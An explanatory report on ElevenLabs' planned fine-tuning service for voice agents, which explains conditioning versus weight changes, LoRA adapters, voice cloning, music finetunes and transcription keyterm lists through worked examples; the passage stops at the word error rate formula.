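# ElevenLabs' fine-tuning offering for speech and agent models, November 2026

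## What ElevenLabs announced, and what fine-tuning changes

ElevenLabs sells AI models that turn text into speech and speech into text. Its platform ElevenAgents lets businesses build voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with callers. On 11 November 2026, at the company's summit in New York, chief executive and co-founder Mati Staniszewski announced that ElevenLabs would help businesses fine-tune some of the models behind these agents. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case data from a business's own conversations. The announcement was a preview. No fine-tuning service went on sale that day, and ElevenLabs gave the timing as "in the coming months".

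Murphy (2026) writes in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, the company's blog post about the summit, that customers will be able to tune ElevenLabs' own voice models and "certain open-source language models". In an agent, the language model reads the transcript of what the caller said and writes the reply. Many engineers would call the open-source models open-weight, because anyone can download their trained parameters and alter them. The offer is probably limited to these two groups because ElevenLabs can retrain models it owns or can download, but not models that other companies keep on their own servers.

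Each business will supply the data from its live deployments. Murphy does not specify whether that means recordings, transcripts, customer ratings or all three. ElevenLabs researchers will work with each business on the training, so the service looks more like a joint engineering project than a self-service feature. The business chooses which metric to improve. Murphy's examples are reliability and a customer satisfaction score (CSAT), usually a rating that a customer gives after a conversation. Staniszewski compared the arrangement to each company having its own stack for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The comparison suggests that ElevenLabs may use reinforcement learning, but it is not a commitment to do so.

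ElevenLabs already adapts models to whole industries. It sells Scribe v3 Medical, a transcription model for healthcare, and Staniszewski said a model for financial services was in development. For these models, ElevenLabs picks the field, does the training and offers the same model to everyone in it, whereas the new service would produce a model for one company.

"Voice model" could mean only the models that generate speech, or it could also include the Scribe models that transcribe it. The wider reading is more likely, because Murphy introduces the offer straight after describing Scribe v3 Medical and presents it as the next step, from models for an industry to models for a single company. Murphy sometimes uses the present tense, writing that businesses "can" bring their data and pick their metrics, but these sentences also describe the planned service.

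In the passage on fine-tuning, Murphy gives no price, start date, list of eligible models, training method or results from a customer who has tried it. Murphy also doesn't say how much data a business needs, how often ElevenLabs would retrain a model, or what terms would govern the data and the finished model. ElevenLabs' summit page has a short description of Staniszewski's keynote that doesn't mention fine-tuning. By early December 2026, no transcript of the talk, press report or later company post with the missing details had turned up.

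ElevenLabs has grown very fast. It raised its first funding in 2022 at a valuation of $9 million, and in September 2026 it announced that a $300 million purchase of employees' shares had valued it at $22 billion (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its revenue in July was reportedly $600 million (Dina, 2026). Large organizations account for 55% of that revenue, up from 40% a year earlier, according to the announcement of its new finance chief (ElevenLabs, 2026). When it hired a chief revenue officer, the company reported that its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week (ElevenLabs, 2026), which is about 25 a second.

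Those conversations are the raw material for the new service, and some businesses have far more of them than others. ElevenLabs counts 10 million agents launched on its technology. With 15 million conversations a week, that averages one and a half per agent, so most agents can be handling no more than a few a week, if any. Their owners would have little to train on. Urban Company, an Indian home-services firm, would have much more. It uses ElevenLabs' text-to-speech for automated trainers and relationship managers, whose calls total as much as 5 million minutes a month, according to ElevenLabs. If the service depends on live data, it will suit companies like Urban Company far better.

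### One sentence through a voice agent

A typical voice agent runs three models in sequence, and fine-tuning each one fixes different faults. Suppose a customer rings a phone company in Scotland and asks, "I'm moving to Leith on Friday, can you switch my broadband over?"

The phone line delivers this as a stream of numbers, traditionally 8,000 a second, that trace the shape of the sound wave. A speech-to-text model converts the stream into written words. ElevenLabs calls its speech-to-text models Scribe. At its first summit, in November 2025, the company introduced Scribe v2 Realtime, a version for live conversation, and said it transcribes speech in under 150 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

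Leith, a district of Edinburgh, and Keith, a town in north-east Scotland, sound almost the same over a poor line. If a caller says "Leith" and the speech-to-text model outputs "Keith", the language model cannot check the audio, because it receives only text. A good language model might still produce a question about the address, especially if it has the customer's records to compare. But a phone company whose callers often mention Scottish place names has a reason to tune the speech-to-text model itself, because improving the other two models would not prevent the transcription error.

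The language model comes next. It receives the transcript, the phone company's instructions for its agent, and any relevant facts from the company's systems. It then produces a text reply, perhaps offering to move the connection on Friday and asking whether morning or afternoon is better. It can also trigger an action, such as a booking. The business configures and deploys the agent on ElevenLabs' ElevenAgents platform, though the language model itself may come from another developer. Faults at this stage involve content or judgement. For example, the reply might promise an engineer's visit that the company does not offer, or use four sentences when one is enough.

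At the New York summit, ElevenLabs also previewed Interaction Engine, a system that will manage turn-taking and interruptions and choose a language model for each part of an exchange. In Murphy's example, a cheap model sorts the requests first, and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) handles complex tasks. ElevenLabs has not spelled out what this means for fine-tuning, but if a business tunes an open-weight model and the system routes hard cases to another company's closed model, the tuning will affect only the easier part of the agent's work.

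Last, a text-to-speech model turns the written reply into audio. ElevenLabs launched its newest, Eleven v4 and the faster Eleven v4 Turbo, on 28 September (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*). Both support more than 90 languages. In blind tests, listeners preferred Eleven v4 to competing models about 75% of the time, with results between 65% and 81%. These are the company's own figures for listeners in general. They do not measure whether a phone company's customers will find the voice reassuring, or whether it will pronounce every street in Edinburgh correctly. Tuning the model for a single business might help with both.

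Turbo is the variant meant for agents, where delay matters most. Staniszewski and Dabkowski put its median inference latency, the time the model spends computing, at about 100 milliseconds. They put its median time to first speech at about 150 milliseconds, against 262 to 814 for the other models they compared.

They add that Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. That is true of the speech stage alone, but a caller waits for every stage. The 150 milliseconds for speech and the 150-millisecond limit that ElevenLabs gave for Scribe v2 Realtime add up to as much as 300 milliseconds, before counting the language model's time. This sum is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different years and ElevenLabs may have measured them differently. Engineers also save some time by overlapping the stages, so that the agent starts speaking while the language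 model is still generating the rest of the reply. Even so, there is little time to spare, and a tuned model that ran noticeably slower than the original would be a poor choice for a phone agent, however good its answers were.

Weeks before the summit, ElevenLabs argued for controlling the whole chain. Staniszewski and Dabkowski wrote that rival builders combine parts from different vendors and leave users unable to refine the results for their own purposes, whereas ElevenLabs optimized Turbo and ElevenAgents as one system. The fine-tuning offer extends that argument to individual customers, but the open-weight language models in the offer will presumably come from other vendors, which weakens the argument slightly.

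### Weights, conditioning and fine-tuning

All three models are neural networks. A neural network converts its input, whether sound or text, into lists of numbers, then transforms those lists in repeated steps to produce an output. Most of the computation is multiplication by large grids of numbers, called matrices. A step with matrix *W* multiplies its input list *x* to give *Wx*, which the network then processes further. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

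Training works by small corrections. The developer runs an example through the model and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the output fell from the desired one. For a speech-to-text model the desired output is the correct transcript. The developer then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose or fell slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

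W ← W − η∇L

In this formula, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the list of slopes showing how *L* changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights and repeats this step over an enormous body of general data. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and repeats the step on a much smaller dataset, such as several thousand calls to one phone company with corrected transcripts. The model keeps most of its general ability while adapting to what is distinctive about those calls. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the developer scores the model's outputs and doesn't need to supply correct answers.

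Conditioning leaves the weights alone. It steers the model with extra input at the moment of use, such as a written instruction or a sample of a voice. One can write the output of a model as

y = f(x, c; W)

where *x* is the caller's request, *c* is the additional material and *W* now stands for all the weights together. Conditioning changes *c*, and fine-tuning changes *W*. If the phone company adds a line to its agent's instructions listing the districts it serves, that is conditioning. If it retrains the language model on a year of calls that mention those districts, that is fine-tuning.

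Much of what ElevenLabs' customers do today is conditioning, which changes the output without changing the model. A user of Eleven v4 can put a tag such as "laughs" or "said angrily" in the text, or describe in ordinary language how to deliver a line. Memory, another feature that ElevenLabs announced in New York, appears to work the same way. Murphy describes an agent that condenses each conversation into a structured record and consults it when the customer returns. The record is stored outside the model, so the agent can recall that a customer prefers Spanish without further training.

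Marketing language tends to blur this distinction. In 2025 ElevenLabs introduced Agent Coaching & Evaluation as a layer "that helps agents learn from every interaction", which sounds very close to the new promise. "Learn" could mean that somebody revises the agent's instructions after reviewing its calls, or that the model's weights change. In the November 2026 announcement, by contrast, ElevenLabs explicitly promises to fine-tune the models.

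Conditioning is the better tool for many purposes. It takes effect at once, and a business can undo it by deleting a sentence. But the model has to process the extra material again on every call, and only a limited amount fits. Some things are also very hard to put into instructions. A company may have 50,000 recordings of its best staff calming angry customers and still be unable to write down what they do. Fine-tuning can use those recordings directly, and afterwards the prompt doesn't have to describe the behaviour on each call.

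Before a fine-tuned model can be used, somebody has to collect and check the examples, pay for the training and test the result. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at whatever the new data leave out, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a language model tuned only on house moves might handle billing disputes less well than before. Fine-tuning is also a bad way to store facts that change. If the phone company raises its prices in January, it should update the document that the agent consults rather than the model's weights.

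Fine-tuning may not carry over when ElevenLabs changes the underlying model. Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe Eleven v4 as having "an entirely new architecture", meaning that the network is structured differently from its predecessors, and changes to the weights of one architecture do not generally transfer to another. A business that had tuned an earlier ElevenLabs model would have had to choose in September 2026 between keeping its customized version and moving to the better general one, unless it had saved its data and was ready to train again. Future customers may face the same choice at each major release, and ElevenLabs has not indicated how it would handle this.

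### Adapters

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. A common economy is to freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, known as an adapter. The most widely used version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

W' = W + BA

Training changes only *A* and *B*, and *W* stays fixed. *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Their product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so the two can be added.

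There are fewer numbers to train because two thin matrices can be multiplied to fill a large one. For example, multiplying a column with the entries 1, 0, 2 by a row with the entries 3, 1, 0 turns six numbers into a grid of nine, with the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0). The nine numbers are not independent. Every row is a multiple of (3, 1, 0), so the grid has a rank of one. Using *r* columns and *r* rows allows a rank of up to *r*, and thus more varied corrections to *W*, but there are more numbers to train.

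A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a mid-sized language model, has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter for it, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix.

Training usually begins with *B* full of zeros, so *BA* is also zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. The corrections described above then apply only to *A* and *B*. This saves memory, because common training methods store about three extra numbers for every weight they train (its current slope and two running averages). For the matrix above, that means some 50 million extra numbers in full fine-tuning and about 393,000 with the adapter. Computing time falls much less, because every training example still has to pass through the entire model.

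An engineer can either merge an adapter into the model or keep it separate. To merge it, the engineer computes *BA* once and adds it to *W* permanently. The resulting matrix is the same size as *W*, so the model runs as fast as it did before, which suits a phone agent that has only a few hundred milliseconds to respond. If the adapter stays separate, one copy of the large model can serve many businesses, with each caller's request passing through the adapter for the relevant business. This takes a little extra computation per call, but the provider doesn't have to store and run a full model for every customer.

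The low rank is also a limitation, because a rank-16 adapter can make only a narrow range of changes to each matrix. That is often enough to shift a model's style, vocabulary or behavior in a familiar task. It is less often enough to teach the model something remote from its earlier training, such as a language that was rare in its training data. Raising the rank allows a wider range of changes. At rank 64, the adapter in the example would have 524,288 weights, still only about 3% of the number in the full matrix.

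ElevenLabs has not disclosed which technique it will use. Adapters would suit a service meant to provide separately tuned models to many businesses, but this is an inference from common practice. The company may instead retrain all the weights, or treat its voice models differently from its language models. The technique would matter less to a customer than the model being tuned. An adapter for an open-weight language model works with any copy of that model, so a business that received the file could in principle take it to another provider, whereas an adapter for Eleven v4 would be useless without access to that model.

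## Customizing how a voice sounds

A business may want its agent to have a particular person's voice, speak in a certain manner, or pronounce the business's own names and terms correctly. ElevenLabs already sells tools for all three. Only Professional Voice Cloning changes the speech model's weights, while the other tools are forms of conditioning.

| What the business wants | Tool on sale | Changes weights? |
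|---|---|---|
| A particular speaker's voice | Instant Voice Cloning | No |
| A closer copy of that voice | Professional Voice Cloning | Yes |
| A manner of delivery | Tags and punctuation in the text | No |
| Correct pronunciation | Phonetic spelling, pronunciation dictionaries | No |

A clone copies both a speaker's identity and their delivery, so the two are hard to separate in practice. According to *Instant Voice Cloning*, ElevenLabs' guide to the quicker method, an actor who records in a slow monotone will get a slow, monotonous clone.

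### Cloning from a short sample

To make an Instant Voice Clone, a user uploads or records one to two minutes of clear speech, names the voice, confirms that they have the right and consent to clone it, and saves it. The clone is ready immediately because there is no training. *Voice cloning*, ElevenLabs' explainer on both methods, describes the recording as a conditioning signal, which the text-to-speech model uses each time it generates speech to match the voice. In the formula y = f(x, c; W), *x* is the text to be spoken, *c* includes the recording, and the model's weights, *W*, stay the same.

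A minute of speech contains only a few of the sounds and moods that a person can produce. The model fills in the rest from the other voices in its original training, which ElevenLabs calls making "an educated guess". This works well for most voices but less well for very unusual ones, or for accents that were rare in the training data. The results are also less consistent when the text calls for speech very unlike the sample. For example, a voice cloned from calm narration may sound like somebody else when it needs to sound upset.

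Longer recordings barely help. ElevenLabs advises against recordings over three minutes, and reports that some users got excellent results from 30 seconds of audio while others did worse with 10 minutes. Recording quality matters more than length, because the model imitates mouth clicks and background noise along with the accent and breathing.

Commercial use of an Instant clone requires the Starter plan or above, according to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*. The company's pages are inconsistent about identity checks. The explainer lists a "voice-captcha", a test that the speaker is present, for both cloning methods. But Limebear, in *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, mentions only a confirmation of consent for Instant clones, and the step-by-step guide doesn't include a voice test either. Limebear's account is probably correct.

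### Cloning by fine-tuning

Professional Voice Cloning starts with far more audio. A user on the Creator plan or above uploads recordings of a single speaker. The minimum is 30 minutes, and ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* recommends two to three hours. The user can then run tools that remove background noise or separate speakers.

The user then verifies the voice by reading a few short lines into a microphone, and ElevenLabs compares the new recording with the uploaded ones. An honest user can fail by using a different microphone, speaking in a different tone, or reading a line twice. Anyone who fails every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support for a reset.

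The job then joins a queue. When a slot opens, ElevenLabs builds a dataset from the recordings and fine-tunes its model on that dataset. The company has not disclosed whether it updates the whole network or trains only an adapter.

ElevenLabs gives conflicting figures for how long this takes. The explainer on voice cloning gives "minutes rather than seconds". The guide to Professional Voice Cloning mostly gives three to six hours, as does Limebear, but the guide's list of status messages gives 6 to 24 hours once training begins. The shortest figure appears only in the general explainer, so a business would be wise to allow a full day.

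A Professional clone should be steadier than an Instant one across different kinds of speech, and better at emotion. ElevenLabs calls it "virtually indistinguishable" from the speaker but cites no listening test for that claim. The training also copies flaws in the recordings, such as a room's echo or a habit of saying "um", as part of the voice. Eleven v4 reproduces these flaws more faithfully than earlier models did. ElevenLabs also advises keeping to one speaking style, since mixing animated and subdued recordings can make the clone unstable. Users cannot edit a finished clone, so changing its accent or tone means training a new one on different recordings.

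Eleven v4 gives the user one control after training, a slider called Clone Strength. Higher settings keep the output closer to the training recordings, while lower ones smooth the voice and leave more room for varied performance. ElevenLabs recommends 0% for most purposes and 50% for distinctive accents, but does not explain how the slider works. With an adapter, engineers can get a similar effect by multiplying the correction *BA* by a number between zero and one before adding it to *W*.

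On Eleven v4, a voice cloned from a Glaswegian speaking English should keep the Glasgow accent in English but sound like a native speaker in Spanish. A business that wants the Glasgow accent in both languages would have to test whether the model can produce it in Spanish.

The strictest limit is that users can make a Professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned. If a company hires an actor, the actor has to create and verify the clone on their own account, then share it with the company through a private link. Plans also cap the number of Professional clones: one on Creator and Pro, three on Scale, ten on Business, and a negotiated number for enterprise customers.

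Professional Voice Cloning also gives some idea of what happens to tuned voices when ElevenLabs releases a new model. Each clone needs separate training for each model. Most clones train on Eleven v4 automatically, and owners of the rest can start the training by clicking a plus sign next to the model's name. ElevenLabs can retrain clones because it still has the recordings. The company warns that a clone on v4 may sound "substantially different" from the same clone on v3, and suggests that users compare the two on their own material. ElevenLabs could handle the planned business service in the same way.

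### Directing delivery and pronunciation

Tags are the main way to control delivery in Eleven v4. They go in square brackets just before or after the words they apply to, and can be as long as "low, steady voice, restrained urgency". Ellipses add pauses, and capital letters add emphasis. These matter more in v4 because it lacks the speed setting of earlier models.

How well a tag works depends on the voice. *Best practices*, ElevenLabs' guide to writing text for its speech models, explains that v4 follows a tag more readily if the voice's recordings include that kind of delivery. A voice with no whispering in its recordings can usually still whisper, but less reliably, and a serious professional voice may ignore a request to giggle. v4 also generates sound effects, and it sometimes produces one when the tag was meant to direct the voice. A producer can edit a stray sound out of an audiobook,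 but not out of a phone agent's live call.

In an agent, the language model writes the text, so it would also have to write the tags. The "Enhance" button on ElevenLabs' website already works in a similar way, passing a script to a language model with instructions to add tags and emphasis without changing any words. A business could give its agent similar instructions, for example to use a calm, slower voice when refusing a refund. This may be all that some businesses need, if they can describe the manner they want in words.

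Eleven v4 accepts pronunciations written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a standard set of symbols for speech sounds, between forward slashes. The phone company with customers in Leith could write the name as /liːθ/. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that v4 handles these symbols much better than earlier models did, but results still vary with the voice and the phrase. ElevenLabs advises users who need a consistent result to generate the phrase several times and keep the best one, but this does not help on a live call.

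A cruder method is to respell the word. ElevenLabs gives the example of writing "Cloffton" for the surname Claughton. A pronunciation dictionary automates this by listing words with their substitutes. Searches are case-sensitive, and the software applies only the first match, so the order of the list matters. Dictionaries can also hold phonetic entries, but those work only with an older model, Flash v2, so a business using v4 would probably have to rely on respellings.

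Speech models can also misread numbers. ElevenLabs reports that its small, fast Flash v2.5 model reads "$1,000,000" as "one thousand thousand dollars", while the larger Multilingual v2 reads it correctly. For agents, which may not be able to use a slower model, the company suggests telling the language model to write amounts out in words, such as "forty-two dollars and fifty cents", so that the speech model doesn't have to convert digits and symbols.

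### Music Finetunes

Customers can also fine-tune ElevenLabs' music model without help from the company's researchers. With Music Finetunes, they upload recordings in a particular style and get a private version of the model that generates music in that style. They still use the prompt to control the content, mood and tempo of each piece.

According to ElevenLabs' *Music Finetunes*, a user can upload up to 50 tracks of 10 seconds to 10 minutes each, totaling at most 250 minutes. Training takes about 5 to 10 minutes, far less than for a Professional Voice Clone, even though the customer may supply more audio. ElevenLabs doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the training method, the queue, or both. The company recommends variety within a coherent style, because a model tuned on a few similar tracks may produce a near-copy of one of them.

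Before training, an outside service screens every upload for copyrighted music. If it finds any, ElevenLabs rejects the job and keeps the fee. Most users may not upload copyrighted music even if they performed it themselves, although ElevenLabs' launch post, *Introducing Music Finetunes in ElevenCreative*, invited artists to upload "released songs". Enterprise customers that fully own their catalogues can apply to skip the screening.

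The service began on ElevenLabs' website for subscribers on the Creator plan and above. In July 2026 ElevenLabs opened it to developers, who can build it into their own products. In *Finetunes Music API, give your users a unique sonic identity*, Michaelis gives the example of a retailer that trains the model on its own audio and uses the result for every advertising campaign.

A Finetune made for Music v1 doesn't work with Music v2. In its June documentation, ElevenLabs offered Finetunes only for v1 and said a v2 version was coming. In July, v1 was still the default in *Create Music Finetune*, the company's technical reference for developers. By early December, ElevenLabs had announced in *Eleven Music* that it would withdraw v1 on 31 January 2027, and was directing customers to v2.5. It still advertises Finetunes there, without specifying which version they run on. Anyone with a v1 Finetune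 will presumably have to train a new one or lose the style.

Versions 2 and 2.5 do support Audio Reference, which conditions the model on a clip of up to about 30 seconds. ElevenLabs therefore offers both conditioning and fine-tuning for music, as it does for voices. In both products, the customer supplies examples to imitate. The service ElevenLabs announced in New York is more ambitious because the customer will also choose a metric to improve.

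### What tuning a voice model could add

A Professional clone reproduces one person. If a company wants 10 voices, perhaps for different countries or brands, to share one manner of speaking, today it would have to coach all 10 speakers and record two to three hours with each, or 20 to 30 hours altogether. It could instead tune the underlying model once, on many speakers who already talk in the desired way, and then use a short sample to select each voice. *W* would hold the shared manner of speaking and *c* the speaker's identity. Murphy writes of tuning models to a company's "idiosyncrasies" but doesn't mention speaking style, so this is only a guess at what the service might include.

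Experiments on other companies' models suggest that fine-tuning can work, at least for accents. *Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) fine-tuned text-to-speech models on Singapore English and scored how similar their accents were to the real one, with higher scores being better. One of the models, Chatterbox, did poorly when given only a voice sample. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.51 to 0.64 for speakers in the training data and from 0.47 to 0.56 for other speakers. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new voices, as a house style would require. Chatterbox also became better at matching the individual speakers in its training data, so learning the shared accent did not make them sound less like themselves.

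Another version in the same study, based on CosyVoice, learned a separate representation of each speaker instead of relying on a sample. It had the best accent score, 0.66, but works only for speakers in the training data. A company that expects to add voices later would do better with the sample-based approach, even if the match is a little weaker.

The study also shows that a standard quality score can mislead. Chatterbox's naturalness score fell from 3.34 to 2.75 after fine-tuning, but real recordings of Singapore English also score low on this measure, and the researchers interpret the fall as a move towards authentic speech. A Scottish or Singaporean company that judged a tuned voice by such a score alone might reject the version its customers would prefer.

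Fine-tuning can also make speech worse. *Closing the Quality Gap in Low-Resource Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested adapters for VoxCPM2, a multilingual speech model, by having native speakers rate the results. The adapters brought a large improvement in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, apparently because the original model had been weak in rhythm and intonation. In Korean, no adapter produced a significant improvement in the overall rating, and the one with a rank of 64 lowered the naturalness rating from 3.67 to 3.23.

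The researchers' explanation is that the model already spoke Korean well, so there was little to gain, and that the larger adapter overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of a small training set and lost some of its general skill. The usual training measure, the loss on recordings held back from training, did not reveal this. It fell from about 0.83 to between 0.71 and 0.73 at every rank they tried, and was lowest at rank 128.

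For Eleven v4, standard American or British English is presumably like the Korean case. Listeners already prefer v4 to its competitors, so a business that wants its agent to sound "more natural" in general may get little from tuning, or get a worse voice. Tuning should help more where v4's training data are thin, as they may be for regional accents, smaller languages and a company's invented product names.

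Tuning can also improve pronunciation without changing whose voice it is. *UtterTune* (2025) describes an adapter that controls Japanese pitch accent, the pattern of high and low tones that distinguishes some words from others. Listeners' average rating rose from 3.44 to 3.88 on one set of sentences, while an automatic naturalness score showed no significant change on another. Similarity to the sampled speaker stayed at around 0.69. A company with hundreds of awkward names might prefer tuning to maintaining a pronunciation dictionary, although a dictionary is easier to correct when the company adds a product.

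### A bank with one actor and many calls

Suppose a bank wants an agent that speaks in an actor's voice, with the patience of the bank's best employees. It has 45 minutes of recordings the actor made for its old telephone menu, and 3,000 recorded calls handled by its staff.

The bank can test the idea in an afternoon, so it loses little if customers dislike the voice. With the actor's consent, it picks the cleanest two minutes of the recordings, makes an Instant clone from them and has the clone read some typical replies.

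To make a Professional clone, the bank needs the actor to open an account on the Creator plan or above, upload the recordings, read the verification lines and share the finished voice. If the actor has retired or refuses, the bank cannot make the clone.

The bank's 45 minutes of recordings are above the 30-minute minimum but well below the recommended amount, and some may not be usable. If 20 minutes are cheerful mortgage announcements and 25 are calm instructions, keeping only the calm part would leave the bank below the minimum. Since it needs the actor anyway, it should book another session and record at least 95 more minutes in the calm style, for a total of two hours. It can respell its product names to get the right pronunciation, and have the language model write out account balances in words.

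None of this uses the staff calls. If each call lasts five minutes and the employee speaks for half of it, the bank has 125 hours of staff speech, about 40 times as much as a Professional clone can take. But the speech comes from many people, and a clone needs a single speaker who can verify their own voice. The calls could be useful only for the kind of tuning ElevenLabs has announced.

Engineers would first have to isolate the employees' speech, which is easy if the bank recorded each side of the call separately. Otherwise they would need software to separate the voices, which ElevenLabs says is unreliable when people talk over each other and leaves traces in the audio. They would also have to discard noisy calls. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of several speakers and scored the output with an automatic measure of audio quality.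 Clean, expressive recordings improved the score. With poorer or more monotonous recordings, the loss fell just as fast but the score dropped markedly, because the adapter amplified the flaws. The narrow frequency range of a phone line may matter less, since the agent's speech will travel over the same kind of line.

The bank would also have to choose whose manner to copy. Training on all 3,000 calls would teach the model an average of every employee's manner, including those who sound bored or hurried. Training on a few hundred calls by the employees customers find most reassuring would probably work better.

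For each remaining sentence, the engineers could give the model the words and a short sample of that employee's voice, then train it to reproduce how the employee said them. Because the sample already identifies the speaker, the changes to the weights should mostly capture habits the chosen employees share, such as pausing before an account number or slowing down for bad news. On live calls, the bank would supply a sample of the actor instead. The Singapore results give some reason to expect these habits to carry over to a new voice, but tone may be harder to transfer than accent, because accent is present in nearly every word, while the right tone for refusing a loan depends on the sentence's meaning.

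To find out, the bank could have customers compare the tuned and original models in a blind test, with both reading the same replies in the actor's voice. It should separately check that the tuned model still reads amounts and account numbers correctly, since customers judging warmth might not notice a wrong digit.

The actor's Professional clone is a set of changed weights trained on the standard version of Eleven v4. ElevenLabs has not said whether a customer could combine such a clone with a tuned model. The bank might have to retrain the clone on its own tuned version of v4, or settle for an Instant clone.

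## Adapting transcription to an industry's vocabulary

Speech-to-text models make more mistakes with specialist words than with ordinary ones. The names of drugs, investment funds and small towns are rare in general training data, and many sound like more common words. To reduce these errors, a business can supply a list of terms each time it sends audio, use a model the vendor has trained for its industry, or have a model trained on its own recordings.

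A list of terms conditions the model without changing its weights, while training for an industry or a single company changes them. ElevenLabs already offers term lists and medical versions of Scribe. It might add versions for single companies if the "voice models" in the November announcement include Scribe. Otherwise, term lists and industry models will remain the only ways to adapt its transcription.

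Term lists also work with Scribe v2 Medical, according to ElevenLabs' developer documentation, *Transcription*. A hospital can therefore start with a model trained for medical use and add the names of its own doctors and wards.

### Lists of terms

With keyterm prompting, a developer sends Scribe a list of words or phrases along with the audio, and the model becomes more likely to write them. For recordings, the list can hold up to 1,000 terms, compared with the 100 stated in ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2*, and each term can have up to 50 characters and five words. For live speech, the limit is 50 terms and 1,000 characters in total. ElevenLabs used to cap each live term at 20 characters, too few for the antibiotic amoxicillin-clavulanate. It removed that cap in November, according to its *Swift SDK v4* release notes.

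*Keyterm prompting*, a guide for developers from ElevenLabs, uses the company's own name as an example. Without a list of keyterms, the model may transcribe the name as "eleven labs". With "ElevenLabs" on the list, it writes the name correctly. But if the speaker has just mentioned working at many labs, the model still writes "eleven labs", because the context suggests a number. ElevenLabs presents this use of context as an advantage over the custom vocabularies of other models.

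ElevenLabs doesn't explain how Scribe favors listed terms. In one common method, the speech-to-text model assigns each candidate word a probability based on the sound and the surrounding words. The software then multiplies the probability of each listed term by a fixed factor and picks the candidate with the highest result. Suppose the phone company's customer says "Leith" on a poor line, and the model gives "Keith" a probability of 0.6 and "Leith" 0.3. If only "Leith" is on the list and the factor is 4, "Leith" scores 1.2 against 0.6 for "Keith", so the transcript is correct.

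The same factor can create errors. When a caller actually says "Keith", the model might give it 0.75 and "Leith" 0.2. Multiplying by 4 raises "Leith" to 0.8, slightly above "Keith", so the transcript is wrong. A method that takes context into account should make this rarer.

Under this method, a list also doesn't help choose between two terms that are both on it. The phone company serves both Keith and Leith, so it would naturally list both. For the caller who said "Leith", "Keith" would then score 2.4 and "Leith" 1.2, so the transcription would still be wrong. A hospital that lists every drug it prescribes would have the same problem with drugs that sound alike.

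For larger vocabularies, ElevenLabs offers a keyterm library of up to 10,000 terms, each up to 50 characters long. The library works only with Scribe v3 Live, its model for live speech. A developer sends the library with the first piece of audio, and the model uses it only when the audio contains a likely match. This should also limit false matches, because the model ignores most of the vocabulary at any moment, but ElevenLabs has not published a test of this. ElevenLabs recommends the library for vocabularies such as a medical dictionary or a product catalogue, and ordinary keyterms for the few terms that are sure to come up.

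Because the developer supplies both lists at the start of a session, they can differ from call to call. The phone company could look up the caller's number, put the customer's name, street and current package among the 50 keyterms, and put every place it serves in the library. For a customer who lives in Edinburgh, it might include Leith in the keyterms but not Keith. A fine-tuned model has the same weights for every caller, so it cannot adjust in this way unless it also receives information about the call.

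ElevenLabs' official programming kits don't support the library yet, so developers have to connect to the live transcription service directly. A session that uses keyterms, the library or both incurs a single surcharge. ElevenLabs' *What is Speech to Text?* gives the surcharge as 20%, but that figure dates from Scribe v2. At November's list price of $0.20 an hour for recordings, transcribing the bank's 3,000 five-minute calls would cost $50. If the surcharge is still 20%, a list of terms would add $10.

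### The medical models and the planned finance model

Scribe v3 came out on 9 November, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026). ElevenLabs reports that it makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 across 102 languages on FLEURS, a public test in which people read sentences aloud. The live version has a 44% lower "semantic" error rate than Scribe v2 Realtime across 73 languages, a measure that presumably ignores mistakes that don't affect the meaning. Neither figure is much evidence of accuracy on specialist vocabulary, because the sentences in FLEURS are general.

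Murphy writes that Scribe v3 Medical recognizes thousands of complex medical terms "with much greater accuracy" and can tell cycloserine from cyclosporine. Cycloserine is an antibiotic for tuberculosis. Cyclosporine suppresses the immune system, so giving it to a tuberculosis patient by mistake could make the infection worse. Murphy gives no error rate, and one pair of names is weak evidence about the thousands of other terms. Murphy also doesn't say how much clinical audio ElevenLabs used or which languages the model covers.

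By 29 November, ElevenLabs had made Scribe v3 Live Medical available to every business on ElevenAgents, including those that keep their data in the European Union. A clinic can therefore select it for a voice agent, though US healthcare organizations need a separate agreement before sending patient data. For recordings, the newest medical model in ElevenLabs' developer documentation was Scribe v2 Medical as of 24 November, when the documentation listed no medical version of v3.

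The finance model is further off and has no name or release date yet. Murphy's example of a financial term is EBITDA, a measure of profit, but a list of terms could probably handle that, since few other words sound like it. Numbers are harder, because "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse over the phone and a list can't help when callers use both words all the time. A model trained on financial calls might do better if it learned which amounts are plausible for a fee or a mortgage payment, for example.

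An industry model can still be too broad for a particular business. Limebear's *Medical speech to text* gives the example of "MS", which probably means mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) to a cardiologist and multiple sclerosis to a neurologist. Transcribing it as "MS" is correct for both, so the ambiguity matters only when software or a reader has to expand the abbreviation. A heart clinic could resolve the ambiguity with one line in the language model's instructions, without training its own speech-to-text model.

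### Measuring errors on the words that matter

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

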